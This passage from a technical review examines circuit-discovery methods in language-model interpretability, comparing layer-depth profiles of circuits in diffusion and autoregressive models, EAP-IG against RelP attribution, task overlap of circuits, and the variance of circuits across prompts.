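Their appendix also converts the layer numbers for Qwen and Dream into relative depths, but it wrongly divides them by 32, which gives 0.518 for Qwen on Countdown and 0.152 for Dream. LLaMA has 32 layers, but Qwen and Dream have 28, numbered 0 to 27. Dividing by 27 gives 0.61 and 0.18. The error doesn't change the direction of the shift within the pair, but it would distort a comparison with LLaMA, whose centre of 17.1 has a relative depth of 0.55.

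### The 30 strongest edges

The appendix lists the 30 strongest edges of each model for Countdown and for indirect object identification. Dream's edges for Countdown form two clusters. Fourteen lie at the bottom of the network, mostly from the token embedding to attention heads in layer 0. The other 16 start in layers 21 to 27, and 11 of them end at the output. None of the 30 begins or ends in layers 2 to 20.

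Dream's three strongest edges run from the MLP blocks in layers 25, 27 and 26 to the output. The same three edges are Qwen's strongest, in a different order. Dream also has a cluster of edges in layers 0 and 1, where Qwen has only two. Dream's centre of 4.8 therefore lies in a part of the network that none of its strongest edges touch. On this evidence, retraining added attribution in the early layers on Countdown without removing it from the late layers.

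DiffuLLaMA fits the description of an early shift much better. Of its 30 strongest edges, 29 lie entirely within layers 0 to 6, and half start at the MLP block in layer 1.

The lists don't contain the individual scores, but it is possible to compute a centre from them by giving every edge the same weight and counting it at both ends, leaving out the embedding and the output:

| Model, on Countdown | Reported centre, 1,000 edges | Centre of the 30 strongest, equal weights |
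|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Dream | 4.8 | 13.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 17.1 | 8.3 |
| DiffuLLaMA | 5.3 | 2.2 |

The shift has the same direction in both columns, but the centres differ considerably, and weighting the edges equally isn't the main reason. If Dream's list runs from the strongest edge to the weakest, positive weights in that order cannot bring the centre of these 30 edges below 8.3. To bring the overall centre down to 4.8, the other 970 edges would have to lie mostly in the lowest layers. For LLaMA, they would have to lie much later than the top 30. Both are possible, but the reported centres would then depend mainly on a large number of weaker edges. Negative scores could also explain the discrepancy, since the formula adds signed scores.

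For indirect object identification, Dream's reported centre is about three layers later than Qwen's. When the 30 strongest edges are weighted equally, however, Dream's centre is about six layers earlier, at 16.9 compared with 22.8. Most of Qwen's strongest edges lead straight to the output, while most of Dream's connect components within the middle and upper-middle layers.

The amount of reuse depends on the budget too. These are the numbers of edges that appear in both models' top 30:

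| Pair | Indirect object identification | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Dream | 3 | 12 |
| LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA | 20 | 3 |

The second pair fits the hypothesis, with more reuse on the prefix-dominant task, but the strongest edges in the first pair show less reuse on that task. Kong and colleagues also say that Dream tends to preserve more of its original model on prefix-dominant tasks than DiffuLLaMA does, but DiffuLLaMA preserves far more of the 30 strongest edges for indirect object identification.

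The first version of their paper, from January 2026, made the stronger claim that diffusion models abandon their original pathways on global planning tasks, and that retraining "fundamentally reorganizes internal computation". The current version says that retraining selectively preserves or reorganises the inherited computation, which fits better with the 12 edges that Qwen and Dream share on Countdown.

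### Other prompts and other budgets

The reported centres come with 95% bootstrap intervals. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the existing prompts, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies between them. This tests whether a few unusual prompts could have produced the shift, but not how the result would change with differently worded prompts or different settings for the scoring method. Kong and colleagues say the pattern persists when they resample the prompts.

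They also varied the circuit budget from 50 to 1,000 edges. Throughout this range, Countdown and infilling had much earlier centres in both diffusion models than in the originals. Greater-Than had a smaller shift in the same direction, and indirect object identification had no consistent shift toward early layers. The kept edges and the overlap between the models changed with the budget. They therefore claim only that the depth pattern is robust within this range.

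This range is narrow for models with about a million edges or more. Even the largest budget tested leaves out more than 99.8% of the graph, so the test can't show whether a circuit that reproduced most of the model's behaviour would have the same profile. With 800 edges, the subgraph no longer connected the input to the output, which the authors gave as a reason for choosing 1,000. Most of the smaller subgraphs in the test were presumably disconnected too. Disconnected subgraphs can still show the depth of the highest-scoring edges, but they couldn't do the task alone.

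### Changing the number of denoising steps

Kong and colleagues tested Greater-Than with 2, 4 and 8 denoising steps, and infilling with 2 and 4. They report that the shift toward early layers persisted. Its direction did stay the same, but its size on infilling changed with the number of steps.

In the main results, where Dream fills the gap in three steps, its centre is at layer 3.8, 9.9 layers earlier than Qwen's. In the step test, its centre is at about layer 10.6 with either two or four steps, which reduces the difference from Qwen to about 3 layers.

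The number of steps is very unlikely to be the cause. Three lies between two and four, so if the centre changed gradually with the number of steps, it would be about 10.6 at three steps as well. The two experiments probably differed in some other setting, such as the prompts, the positions at which the output was measured, or the method of combining scores from different steps. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and its appendix doesn't resolve the question.

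Cancellation between positive and negative scores could produce a jump of this size. For example, if a model had a total score of 10 in layer 4 and 5 in layer 24, the centre would be (10 × 4 + 5 × 24)/15 = 10.7. If positive and negative scores in layer 24 instead cancelled out, its total would be 0 and the centre would fall to 4, even though the late components were as active as before. Repeating the calculation with absolute scores would show whether similar cancellation happened in Dream.

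The step test also leaves out Countdown, the task with the largest shift. In the paper's illustrations, both diffusion models solve Countdown in 12 steps, which gives early layers more opportunities to receive credit for tokens that the model filled in at earlier steps. Running Countdown with fewer steps, or reporting the centre for the first step alone, would show how much of the shift depends on this.

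The authors did compare the steps of a run with each other. More than 70% of the selected components were the same from one step to another, while the edges between them varied more. They conclude that the model mainly reroutes information among a fixed set of components as it fills in the text. In *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, Dai, Huang and colleagues also find changes in routing. They report that the tokens that attract the most attention change between steps and between layers, whereas in autoregressive models attention tends to settle on a fixed token.

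This stability within a run does not show that the components stay the same when the inference budget changes. A model could use the same components in all 12 steps of a long run and a different set when it has only two.

### Removing shared edges and early layers

Attribution scores are only estimates of what patching would do, so Kong and colleagues also removed parts of the models and measured accuracy.

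Ablating the edges that appear in the top 1,000 for both Qwen and Dream reduced accuracy on indirect object identification to 28.1%. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen unshared edges gave an accuracy of 92.4%, with a variation of 1.2 points over five random draws. The shared edges clearly matter, but it is less clear that they matter because they are shared, since the control matches their number but not their attribution scores. A fairer comparison would ablate unshared edges with equally high scores.

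For Countdown, the ablation targeted the early layers of the diffusion model:

| Condition | Countdown accuracy |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 91.2% |
| Top-ranked heads and MLP dimensions in layers 2 to 8 set to zero | 35.2% |
| Random dimensions or components in layers 16 to 24 set to zero | 89.4% |

The loss is 56 points for the early components and less than 2 for the controls. The paper calls this "unambiguous causal evidence" that the early layers carry out the core of the task. It is good evidence that the diffusion model needs those components, but it falls short of establishing the claimed shift in several ways.

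The most important omission is that the paper reports no such ablation for the autoregressive model. Later layers depend on the output of early ones, so setting strongly active components in layers 2 to 8 to zero might damage Qwen or LLaMA just as much. If it did, the diffusion model's result would not be evidence about the effect of retraining. The paper also does not report how the same ablation affects indirect object identification in the diffusion model. If accuracy on that task fell equally far, the early components would be necessary for language processing in general.

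The ablated layers also don't match the strongest edges well. The paper doesn't specify which of the two diffusion models was ablated. If it was Dream, the early ablation missed layers 0 and 1, which contain the whole early cluster of its top 30 edges, and the late control missed layers 25 to 27, where most of the late cluster starts. The match is better for DiffuLLaMA, because the MLP block in layer 1 sends most of its strong edges to components in layers 2 to 6. For either model, the ablated components came from a ranking by activation, while the centres of gravity come from attribution along edges, and a component can be very active without affecting the answer much.

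The starting accuracy of 91.2% is also puzzling. It is far above the 16.0% that Ye and colleagues measured for Dream on Countdown, so the ablation can't have used an ordinary sample of the same problems. But if it used the 500 prompts that both models solve, accuracy should have been 100% before the ablation. Possible explanations include random sampling during generation, an easier version of the puzzle, and more lenient scoring, but Kong and colleagues don't say which applies.

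### What the early components do

If the early layers of a diffusion model carry Countdown, we might expect them to contain components that specialise in numbers. Kong and colleagues looked for this specialisation in two ways.

The first was a logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the model's final matrix to find which tokens the component promotes. On indirect object identification, components in the autoregressive models that promoted names did so strongly. The researchers measured how far the names among a component's top tokens outscored the other tokens there, and the median was about 0.9 in both autoregressive models, 0.31 in Dream and 0.05 in DiffuLLaMA. They conclude that retraining spreads the evidence over more components.

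On Greater-Than and infilling, however, this conclusion depends mostly on Qwen. The average gap between a component's first and second token on infilling was 3.05 for Qwen, 0.04 for Dream, 0.10 for LLaMA and 0.08 for DiffuLLaMA. Before retraining, LLaMA's components were almost as unspecialised as those of DiffuLLaMA, its diffusion version.

A logit lens is also a poor tool for early layers, because their outputs still have to pass through many later components and needn't resemble the output vocabulary. For example, half of DiffuLLaMA's strongest Countdown edges start at the MLP block in layer 1, whose top tokens are "sierp" and "kwiet", the beginnings of the Polish words for August and April. "Sierp" is a top token for this block on all four tasks, and for the same block in LLaMA on both tasks for which the paper lists it. Much of the block's output therefore seems to have little to do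 with Countdown. If that part changes in size when the prompt changes, it could receive attribution on many tasks.

The second method used automatically generated descriptions of individual neurons in layers 0 to 4. During Countdown, the most common description among LLaMA's active neurons was "numerical values or quantities" (1,012 neurons). In DiffuLLaMA it was "synonyms for happiness or joy" (207 neurons). Such descriptions are often wrong, and the authors rely only on their overall distribution, which is flatter in DiffuLLaMA. Neither method shows what the early layers of a diffusion model contribute to the arithmetic.

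### Other measurements of Dream

*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares the same two models, Qwen2.5 and Dream, by a different method. It measures the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after each layer, which is 1 if the layer leaves the direction unchanged. Dream's similarities closely followed Qwen's through the whole network. LLaDA, which was not retrained from an autoregressive model, had a long stretch of early layers with similarities above 0.95.

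This can be compatible with a shift of almost 12 layers because the two methods measure different things. Cosine similarity reflects everything a layer does to the text, including what it does identically for the clean and corrupted prompts, while attribution counts only what affects the difference between them. A few edges in layers 0 and 1 could become much more important for Countdown while the layers as a whole changed the vectors about as much as before. The similarity result does make it unlikely that retraining completely rebuilt the early layers, and it is consistent with the 12 strong Countdown edges that Dream still shares with Qwen.

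Patching experiments on factual recall also find two active regions in Dream. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used 432 prompts, each with a subject (e.g. a country) and a relation (e.g. "capital of"), and measured how much restoring an attention output helped the model recover the answer. At the subject, the effect was strong in layers 0 to 5 (about 0.25) and almost zero from layer 6 onwards. At the words for the relation, there was a second peak of about 0.20 around layers 18 to 23.

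These results support the view that early attention is important in Dream. They also pose a problem for Kong and colleagues' explanation, because recalling a fact doesn't require the global coordination that Countdown does. LLaDA showed the same pattern in these experiments, which suggests that masked diffusion models may often rely heavily on early attention, whatever the task and however they were trained. Testing this would require running the same edge attribution on LLaDA for both kinds of task.

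Even a shift that survived all these checks would have several possible causes. Retraining changed the objective, the direction of attention, the data and the method of generating text at once, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate their effects. A useful control would be to train Qwen on Dream's 580 billion tokens while keeping the autoregressive objective. If the centre for Countdown also fell in that model, the additional data would be a likelier cause than diffusion.

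## Six tasks, five models and two attribution methods

Kong and colleagues removed early components from a diffusion model and found that its Countdown accuracy collapsed, but they didn't report whether its accuracy on other tasks would have collapsed too. Li and Subramani tested for damage to other tasks, using six tasks and five ordinary language models. For each task, they built one circuit with EAP-IG and another with RelP, then removed each circuit and measured the damage to all six tasks. Depth was a side result, but their data show how much a depth profile can change with the scoring method and circuit size.

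### From 1,000 prompts to one circuit

The models are Gemma 2 2B from Google, Llama-3.2-3B from Meta, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

| Task | What the model has to do | How the corrupted prompt differs |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two two-digit numbers | It is a different addition problem |
| Boolean Logic | Evaluate "true and (false or true)" and the like | One change flips the result |
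| Indirect object identification | Name the person who receives the gift | The two names swap roles |
| CopyColors MCQA | Read about coloured objects and give the letter of the right colour | The options are in another order |
| ARC Easy and ARC Challenge | Give the letter of the right answer to a science exam question | The options are in another order |

In the multiple-choice tasks, the question comes before the options and is the same in both prompts, so every component scores zero on the question's tokens. A depth profile for ARC therefore shows how the model gets from the options to a letter, but not how it processes the science question.

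Li and Subramani use the consensus rule described earlier, which keeps a component if it is in the top K% for at least P% of a task's 1,000 prompts. They set K to 1, 5, 10, 20 or 30, and their main results use K = 10 and P = 50. They then test the circuit on 200 other prompts.

Removing anything from a model does some harm, so they also remove a control set, drawn at random from outside the circuit with the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks. Two of their measures are

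necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

Suppose a model normally scores 90% on addition, 81% without the control set and 36% without the addition circuit. Necessity is then (81 − 36)/90 = 0.5. If removing the circuits of the other five tasks lowers addition to 40% on average, the specificity gap is 4 points, the difference between a 54-point drop and a 50-point drop. In that case, necessity alone would overstate the evidence that the circuit does addition. The third measure, reuse, is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.

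### The same task, two different circuits

Averaging the gradient over five points made almost no difference on these tasks. The rankings from EAP-IG and plain EAP had a mean correlation of 0.977. RelP gave a very different ranking. The correlation between a component's EAP-IG score and the size of its RelP score averaged 0.36, and the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 37% of their components.

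EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, which means they shared about 72% of their components. On average, then, an EAP-IG circuit for addition overlaps more with an EAP-IG circuit for science questions than with a RelP circuit for addition. The Gemma models inflate this difference, for reasons mostly unrelated to the tasks. In the Llama and Qwen models, the overlap between tasks is below 0.5, while the overlap between methods in the Llama models ranges from 0.15 to 0.45.

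The two methods also select different kinds of components. In Gemma 2 2B at K = 10%, MLP blocks make up 93.5% of the EAP-IG circuits on average, but between 19% and 61% of the RelP circuits, depending on the task.

The two methods also find circuits at different depths. Li and Subramani plotted cumulative depth curves for 30 combinations of model and task. In almost all of them, the EAP-IG circuits of components lay earliest and the RelP circuits of components latest. EAP-IG circuits of individual neurons also lay earlier than RelP ones. EAP-IG circuits of components lay mostly in earlier layers, and the other three kinds lay mostly in later ones. Two researchers studying the same model with the same prompts could therefore disagree about whether a task is done early or late if one used only EAP-IG and the other only RelP.

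### Why RelP might place circuits later

One possible cause, as noted earlier, is RelP's rule of holding attention patterns constant. This rule leaves out a component's effects on later attention patterns, and early components have more later layers to affect. In a 28-layer model, a component in layer 2 can influence attention in 25 later layers, compared with two for a component in layer 25. This explanation is an inference that neither Li and Subramani nor the paper that introduced RelP tests.

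*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) adopts the rule for a different reason. An attention head's input affects its output through both the values the head copies and the pattern that weights them. Counting both routes can make the total relevance grow or shrink between layers, which relevance propagation is supposed to prevent.

RelP's half rule could have the same effect on depth. Halving the gradient is correct when the comparison is with zero, but clean and corrupted prompts are usually similar. If the two factors in a product change from 3 and 4 to 3.03 and 4.04, the product rises by about 0.24. The ordinary gradient estimates this rise correctly, but the half rule gives 0.12. All five models have MLPs that multiply two factors in this way. An early component's signal may pass through many of these MLPs before reaching the output, and each one can halve the estimate again.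 The two methods also compute their gradients at different prompts, which could matter.

The mix of heads and MLP blocks can't fully explain the difference in depth, because it also appears in the neuron circuits, which contain no attention heads. Running RelP with its rules switched on one at a time would show which of them shifts the depth curve.

RelP outperforms other attribution methods in some settings. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on indirect object identification and found that, for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, its correlation with activation patching was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RelP beat integrated gradients in almost all settings on Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons chosen by RelP reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the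 right verb form in subject–verb agreement, and removing them eliminated almost all of that preference.

These successes leave open which layers carry a task. RelP's gains were smaller for attention outputs, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that its treatment of attention needs more work. Subject–verb agreement may also be an easy case for a method that treats attention patterns as constant, because a head that copies the subject's number to the verb's position can attend to the same position whether the subject is "parent" or "parents". In indirect object identification, the name that a head attends to has to change.

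### Small circuits lie earlier

Li and Subramani also plotted depth against circuit size, using EAP-IG on components. In every model, the circuits at K = 1% lay earlier than the larger ones, mostly in the early and middle layers. The only exception was Addition in the two Gemma models, where the 1% circuit lay mostly in the last few layers.

These curves are based on very few components. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with eight heads and one MLP block each, or 234 components, so a 1% selection contains three. The consensus rule leaves about two in the circuit for Addition and one or two in the circuits for the other tasks. For the instruction-tuned Gemma, the circuits for Boolean Logic and indirect object identification are empty at this size. The exception for Addition therefore concerns roughly two MLP blocks per model. Llama-3.2-3B has 700 components and Qwen3-4B has 1,188, so their 1% selections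 contain seven and 12.

The mix of components also changes as a circuit grows. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up most of the smallest selections. For Addition, an average selection contains all 28 MLP blocks and 42 heads at K = 10%, and the same 28 blocks and 182 heads at K = 30%, because only heads are left to add. Depth curves therefore mostly show where the strongest MLP blocks are for small circuits and where the heads are for large ones.

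Some flattening is inevitable as K rises, because at K = 100% every circuit would be the whole model and its curve would be a straight diagonal for any task. This partly explains Li and Subramani's finding that larger circuits are spread more evenly. The informative part is that the strongest components come from the early and middle layers rather than the late ones.

In the previous section, the strongest *edges* of Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown were very late, at an average layer of about 23 out of 27. The models and tasks differ, but ranking edges instead of components could produce this contrast on its own. A component's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. Suppose an early MLP block has 100 outgoing edges that each score 0.1, for a total of 10, and a late block has a single edge to the output that scores 4. The early block ranks first among components, but a short list of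 the strongest edges would include the late block's edge and leave out the early block entirely.

### When a circuit contains nearly every MLP block

At K = 10%, a selection from Gemma 2 2B has 24 components. Under EAP-IG, almost all of them are MLP blocks. For Addition, the average selection has 23.7 blocks and 0.3 heads. The model has 26 MLP blocks, one per layer, so a circuit like this takes one component from almost every layer, and its depth curve must be close to the diagonal.

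The average layer of a circuit with 24 of the 26 blocks ranges from 11.5, if the circuit omits layers 24 and 25, to 13.5, if it omits layers 0 and 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, its centre must therefore lie between 0.46 and 0.54. In Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, the average layer of a 70-component circuit could be anything from about 1 to 26.

Li and Subramani recognise this ceiling effect. Their EAP-IG circuits for the two Gemma models differ from the diagonal by 0.15 and 0.11 on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.31 for the Llama and Qwen models. A reader unaware of how the circuits were built might think that Gemma spreads every task evenly over its layers.

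The same ceiling raises reuse and overlap. If each prompt's circuit were 24 blocks picked at random from the 26, each block would appear in about 92% of the selections, so all 26 would pass the 50% threshold and reuse would be 100%. Any two circuits of 24 blocks share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.85. The reported reuse for Gemma 2 2B is between 91% and 100% on every task. Overlaps between tasks in the two Gemma models range from 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean Logic and indirect object identification are identical. A method with no information about the task would give similar figures.

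The control sets are also a problem, because they should contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, all drawn from outside it. If the circuit has 24 of Gemma's 26 blocks, only two are left for the control. A control with fewer blocks than the circuit would probably do less damage, which would make necessity too high. In Gemma 2 2B, mean necessity is 0.47 for EAP-IG circuits and 0.11 for RelP circuits, which contain few enough blocks for a proper match. Part of this difference may be real, but the two numbers aren't comparable. The same problem affects Addition in Llama-3.2-3B, where the EAP-IG circuit contains every MLP block.

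The ceiling doesn't explain all of the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for Boolean Logic and ARC Challenge each include only about 16 of the 28 blocks, and most of their components are heads. Even so, the average specificity gap for that model is slightly below zero.

### Components, neurons and features

An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, so a block can easily be important for two tasks that use different neurons inside it. Li and Subramani therefore repeated the experiments with single neurons. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons each. Li and Subramani use each neuron's activation before the block's last matrix mixes the neurons. Arora and colleagues had found that using these activations gives circuits about 100 times smaller than using the individual entries of the block's output.

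The results at K = 10% and P = 50% are nearly the reverse of those for components:

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 90.7% | 61.1% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of components are consistent across prompts, but removing a task's own circuit harms performance on that task hardly more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits of neurons are much more task-specific, but few of their neurons recur from one prompt to the next. These results come from zero ablation. Mean ablation, using averages over corrupted prompts, gave the same pattern, with specificity gaps of 1.6, 6.9, 36.1 and 30.7 points.

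The low reuse of neurons across prompts limits what their depth profile can show. For ARC Challenge in Gemma 2 2B, each prompt's EAP-IG circuit has about 24,000 neurons, and only about 170 of them recur in at least half of the prompts. The published depth curve describes only these recurring neurons, which are less than 1% of what the method selected for any one prompt. The other neurons could lie at quite different depths without changing the curve.

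A gap of almost 30 points doesn't mean that the circuits are separate, because removing another task's neurons from Gemma 2 2B still reduced accuracy on Addition, CopyColors and the ARC tasks by 26% to 31%. Circuit size also complicates the comparison. The CopyColors circuit in this model has about 6,900 neurons, more than five times the average for the other tasks, so removing it would probably do more harm even if its neurons had no special connection with CopyColors. Size can't explain the result for ARC Challenge, because its circuit is far smaller than the others and removing it still does more harm.

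Li and Subramani also built circuits for Gemma 2 2B from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the residual stream as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. The feature circuits had about a tenth as many components as the neuron circuits, and their average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons. Most of the increase came from Addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Specificity was about the same for both.

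The autoencoders also introduce a depth bias. Their features miss 6% of the variance in the residual stream at layer 0 but 53% at layer 22. The study holds the missing part fixed when it removes features, so a depth profile built from features would probably understate the contribution of the late layers.

Results for indirect object identification suggest that a consensus circuit can leave out the features that select the answer. Gemma 2 2B got this task right on every prompt, both before and after Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that recurred across prompts. When they instead removed each prompt's own top 10% of features, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats, so its probability fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.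 A depth profile of the consensus circuit would therefore show where the model represents the template.

Boolean Logic also had a necessity near zero, but Gemma 2 2B was barely better than chance at it to begin with. In the feature experiment, the model answered about 51% of these true-or-false problems correctly before any ablation, so ablation had almost no above-chance accuracy to remove.

### Necessary for one task or for all of them

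A circuit can recur on every prompt and be essential for the task, and still show little about where the model does that task. Suppose the circuits for addition and for science questions share eight components in the first four layers, with an average layer of 1.5. Each circuit also has two components of its own, in layer 5 for addition and in layer 20 for science questions. The average layers of the two circuits are

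(8 × 1.5 + 2 × 5)/10 = 2.2 and (8 × 1.5 + 2 × 20)/10 = 5.2

Both tasks appear to be located in early layers, only three layers apart, although the components that distinguish them are 15 layers apart. Removing either circuit would ruin both tasks, so necessity would be high for both circuits and couldn't be used to detect this mismatch.

To isolate what is unique to a task, Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into the components they share and the components found in only one of them. Removing the shared components did the most damage. Removing the unique components did no more damage than removing a matched random set, except for Addition. They suggest that the unique components are either noise from the scoring method or relevant to the task but insufficient on their own. So for most tasks, the depth of the unique components doesn't reliably show which layers carry the task either.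 Li and Subramani also propose selecting components whose score is high for one task relative to the others, which would at least keep general-purpose components out of the depth profile.

Circuits look more task-specific when they are tested for sufficiency. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) keeps only the circuit and measures how much of the model's performance remains. For ten pairs of tasks, EAP-IG circuits found on one task scored below 0.30 on the other in 13 of 20 cases, where 1 means full performance. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for completing sequences scored −0.02 on a task of matching entities with their attributes.

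The two results are compatible if every task needs the shared components plus some of its own. Removing the shared components then ruins performance on every task, but keeping only one task's circuit isn't enough to perform another. It is still hard to explain why removing the unique components usually does so little harm in Li and Subramani's experiments. The studies use different tasks and mostly different models, and backup components could also make up for the loss.

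Li and Subramani take seriously the possibility that the overlap is a real property of the models rather than a failure of the method. Training may favour general operations, such as retrieving an item from earlier in the text, that a model can apply to many tasks. They cite Merullo and colleagues (2024), who found that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their attention heads and attributed this to a copying step that both tasks require. On this view, certain layers would form a retrieval stage, and it would be a mistake to ask where the model does addition as a whole.

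The evidence for this reply is mixed. CopyColors resembles one of the two tasks in the earlier work, but its circuit overlaps about as much with that of Addition, with which it shares no obvious algorithm. In Llama-3.2-3B, 19 of the 22 components shared by all six tasks are MLP blocks, and Li and Subramani haven't established what these blocks do. They give two conflicting accounts of the other three, which are attention heads. In one, all three mostly attend to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests they are generic machinery. In the other, more detailed account, the set of heads is partly different and only one clearly does this. Another head behaves as a reusable retrieval component would, sending 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, much of it to the digits in Addition and the names in indirect object identification.

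Low neuron overlap between tasks doesn't establish that they use different computations within a shared block. Different tasks do use mostly different neurons in the shared blocks, with overlaps of at most 0.19 except between the two ARC tasks. But different prompts of the same task also have few neurons in common, even though prompts like 47 + 63 and 25 + 38 are both addition problems.

Ordinary training can also change these results without any change in architecture or objective. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, a model with public checkpoints, through its training on about four trillion tokens. Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. The necessity of the 30% circuit for indirect object identification fell from 0.5–0.7 to 0.09–0.13 after a late stage of training on about 51 billion tokens of selected data. Much more additional training than this separates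 Dream from Qwen, which strengthens the case for the control experiment that Kong and colleagues' study lacks.

The largest model in the study has 4 billion parameters. Li and Subramani note that larger models may have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific. None of the six tasks requires several steps of reasoning or a long answer. On a task such as Countdown, where a model writes intermediate results and then uses them, a single prompt might need different components at different points in the answer, and a consensus circuit would also average over those differences.

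## Drawing new prompts and rewording them

Li and Subramani found that circuits of neurons have little in common from one prompt to the next. A circuit for a whole task therefore depends on which prompts the researcher used, much as the result of an opinion poll depends on who happened to answer. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, take this comparison literally and treat every circuit as an estimate from a sample. The target for an edge e is

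μ_e = the average effect of patching e over all possible prompts of the task

The researcher has only n prompts, averages each edge's scores over them, and keeps the edges with the highest averages. A depth profile built from these edges is also an estimate.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish three ways in which the result can vary:

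| Kind of variance | What changes | What varies as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | The prompts, but not their template: other names in the same sentence | The circuit |
| Rephrasing | The template: the same question in other words | The circuit |
| Sample-wise | The single prompt on which the researcher tests a circuit | The faithfulness score |

### New prompts of the same kind

Méloux and colleagues first measured the exact patching effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation between prompts was often close to half of an edge's average effect. EAP's estimates varied more, and their standard deviation often exceeded the average.

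An average can still be fairly accurate despite variation of this size. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to 10% of the mean. But even small errors can change which edges fall above the cut-off. If the 20th and 21st strongest edges score 0.50 and 0.49, a change of a few per cent is enough to swap them, and when many edges have similar scores, many can swap at once.

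To see how much circuits change, the researchers drew 100 bootstrap samples from their prompts. They reran EAP-IG and the edge selection on each sample, then computed the Jaccard overlap between every pair of circuits. They repeated the comparison with newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
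| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect objects | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, indirect objects | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | Not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, subject–verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not tested |

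Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should count as stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. Only one of the eight rows meets this threshold.

On the five rows that have all three figures, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. These averages suggest that rewording the prompts changes a circuit less than redrawing them does, but the bootstrap and new-dataset experiments probably also differed in something else, such as the number of prompts or edges. Two bootstrap samples should differ from each other about as much as two new datasets of the same size. The error rates also suggest that the experiments differed. For indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits from the bootstrap gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, and those from new datasets on 15%.

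The circuits were also very small. In a related test with the same method, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had 7 edges for indirect objects, 16 for Greater-Than and 25 for subject–verb agreement. Two seven-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of 5/9 (0.56), so some of the low figures may come from a few edges being swapped near the cut-off.

### Weighting each gradient by the movement of the signal

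Wu and colleagues trace part of the resampling variance to the formula of EAP-IG, which multiplies the total change in a signal by the average gradient. This ignores when the signal changed. A steep gradient should count for little if the signal hardly moved while the gradient was steep. Their alternative, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), pairs each gradient with the movement of the signal at that point:

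score(e) = Σ (e_{k+1} − e_k) · ∇M(x_k), summed over k = 0, …, K − 1

Here x_k is the blend k/K of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and e_k is the signal on the edge at that blend.

An example from their proof has two branches whose outputs simply add up. The table divides the path between the prompts into thirds.

| Part of the path | Signal A rises by | Gradient of A | Signal B rises by | Gradient of B |
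|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Middle third | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Last third | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Patching shows the real effects: A contributes 2/3 and B contributes 1. CEAP gives A a score of 1/3 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3 and gives B a score of 1, both correct. EAP-IG multiplies A's total rise of 5/3 by its average gradient of 2/3, which makes 1.11, and gives B 3 × 1/3 = 1. It therefore ranks the weaker branch first. (The published integrals make both EAP-IG scores three times as large, because they leave out a division by 3, but the order is the same.)

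CEAP ranks branches correctly when the output is their sum. But a transformer also combines signals in other ways, and testing a circuit involves patching many edges at once, which moves the signals off the path along which CEAP scored them. This may be why CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's.

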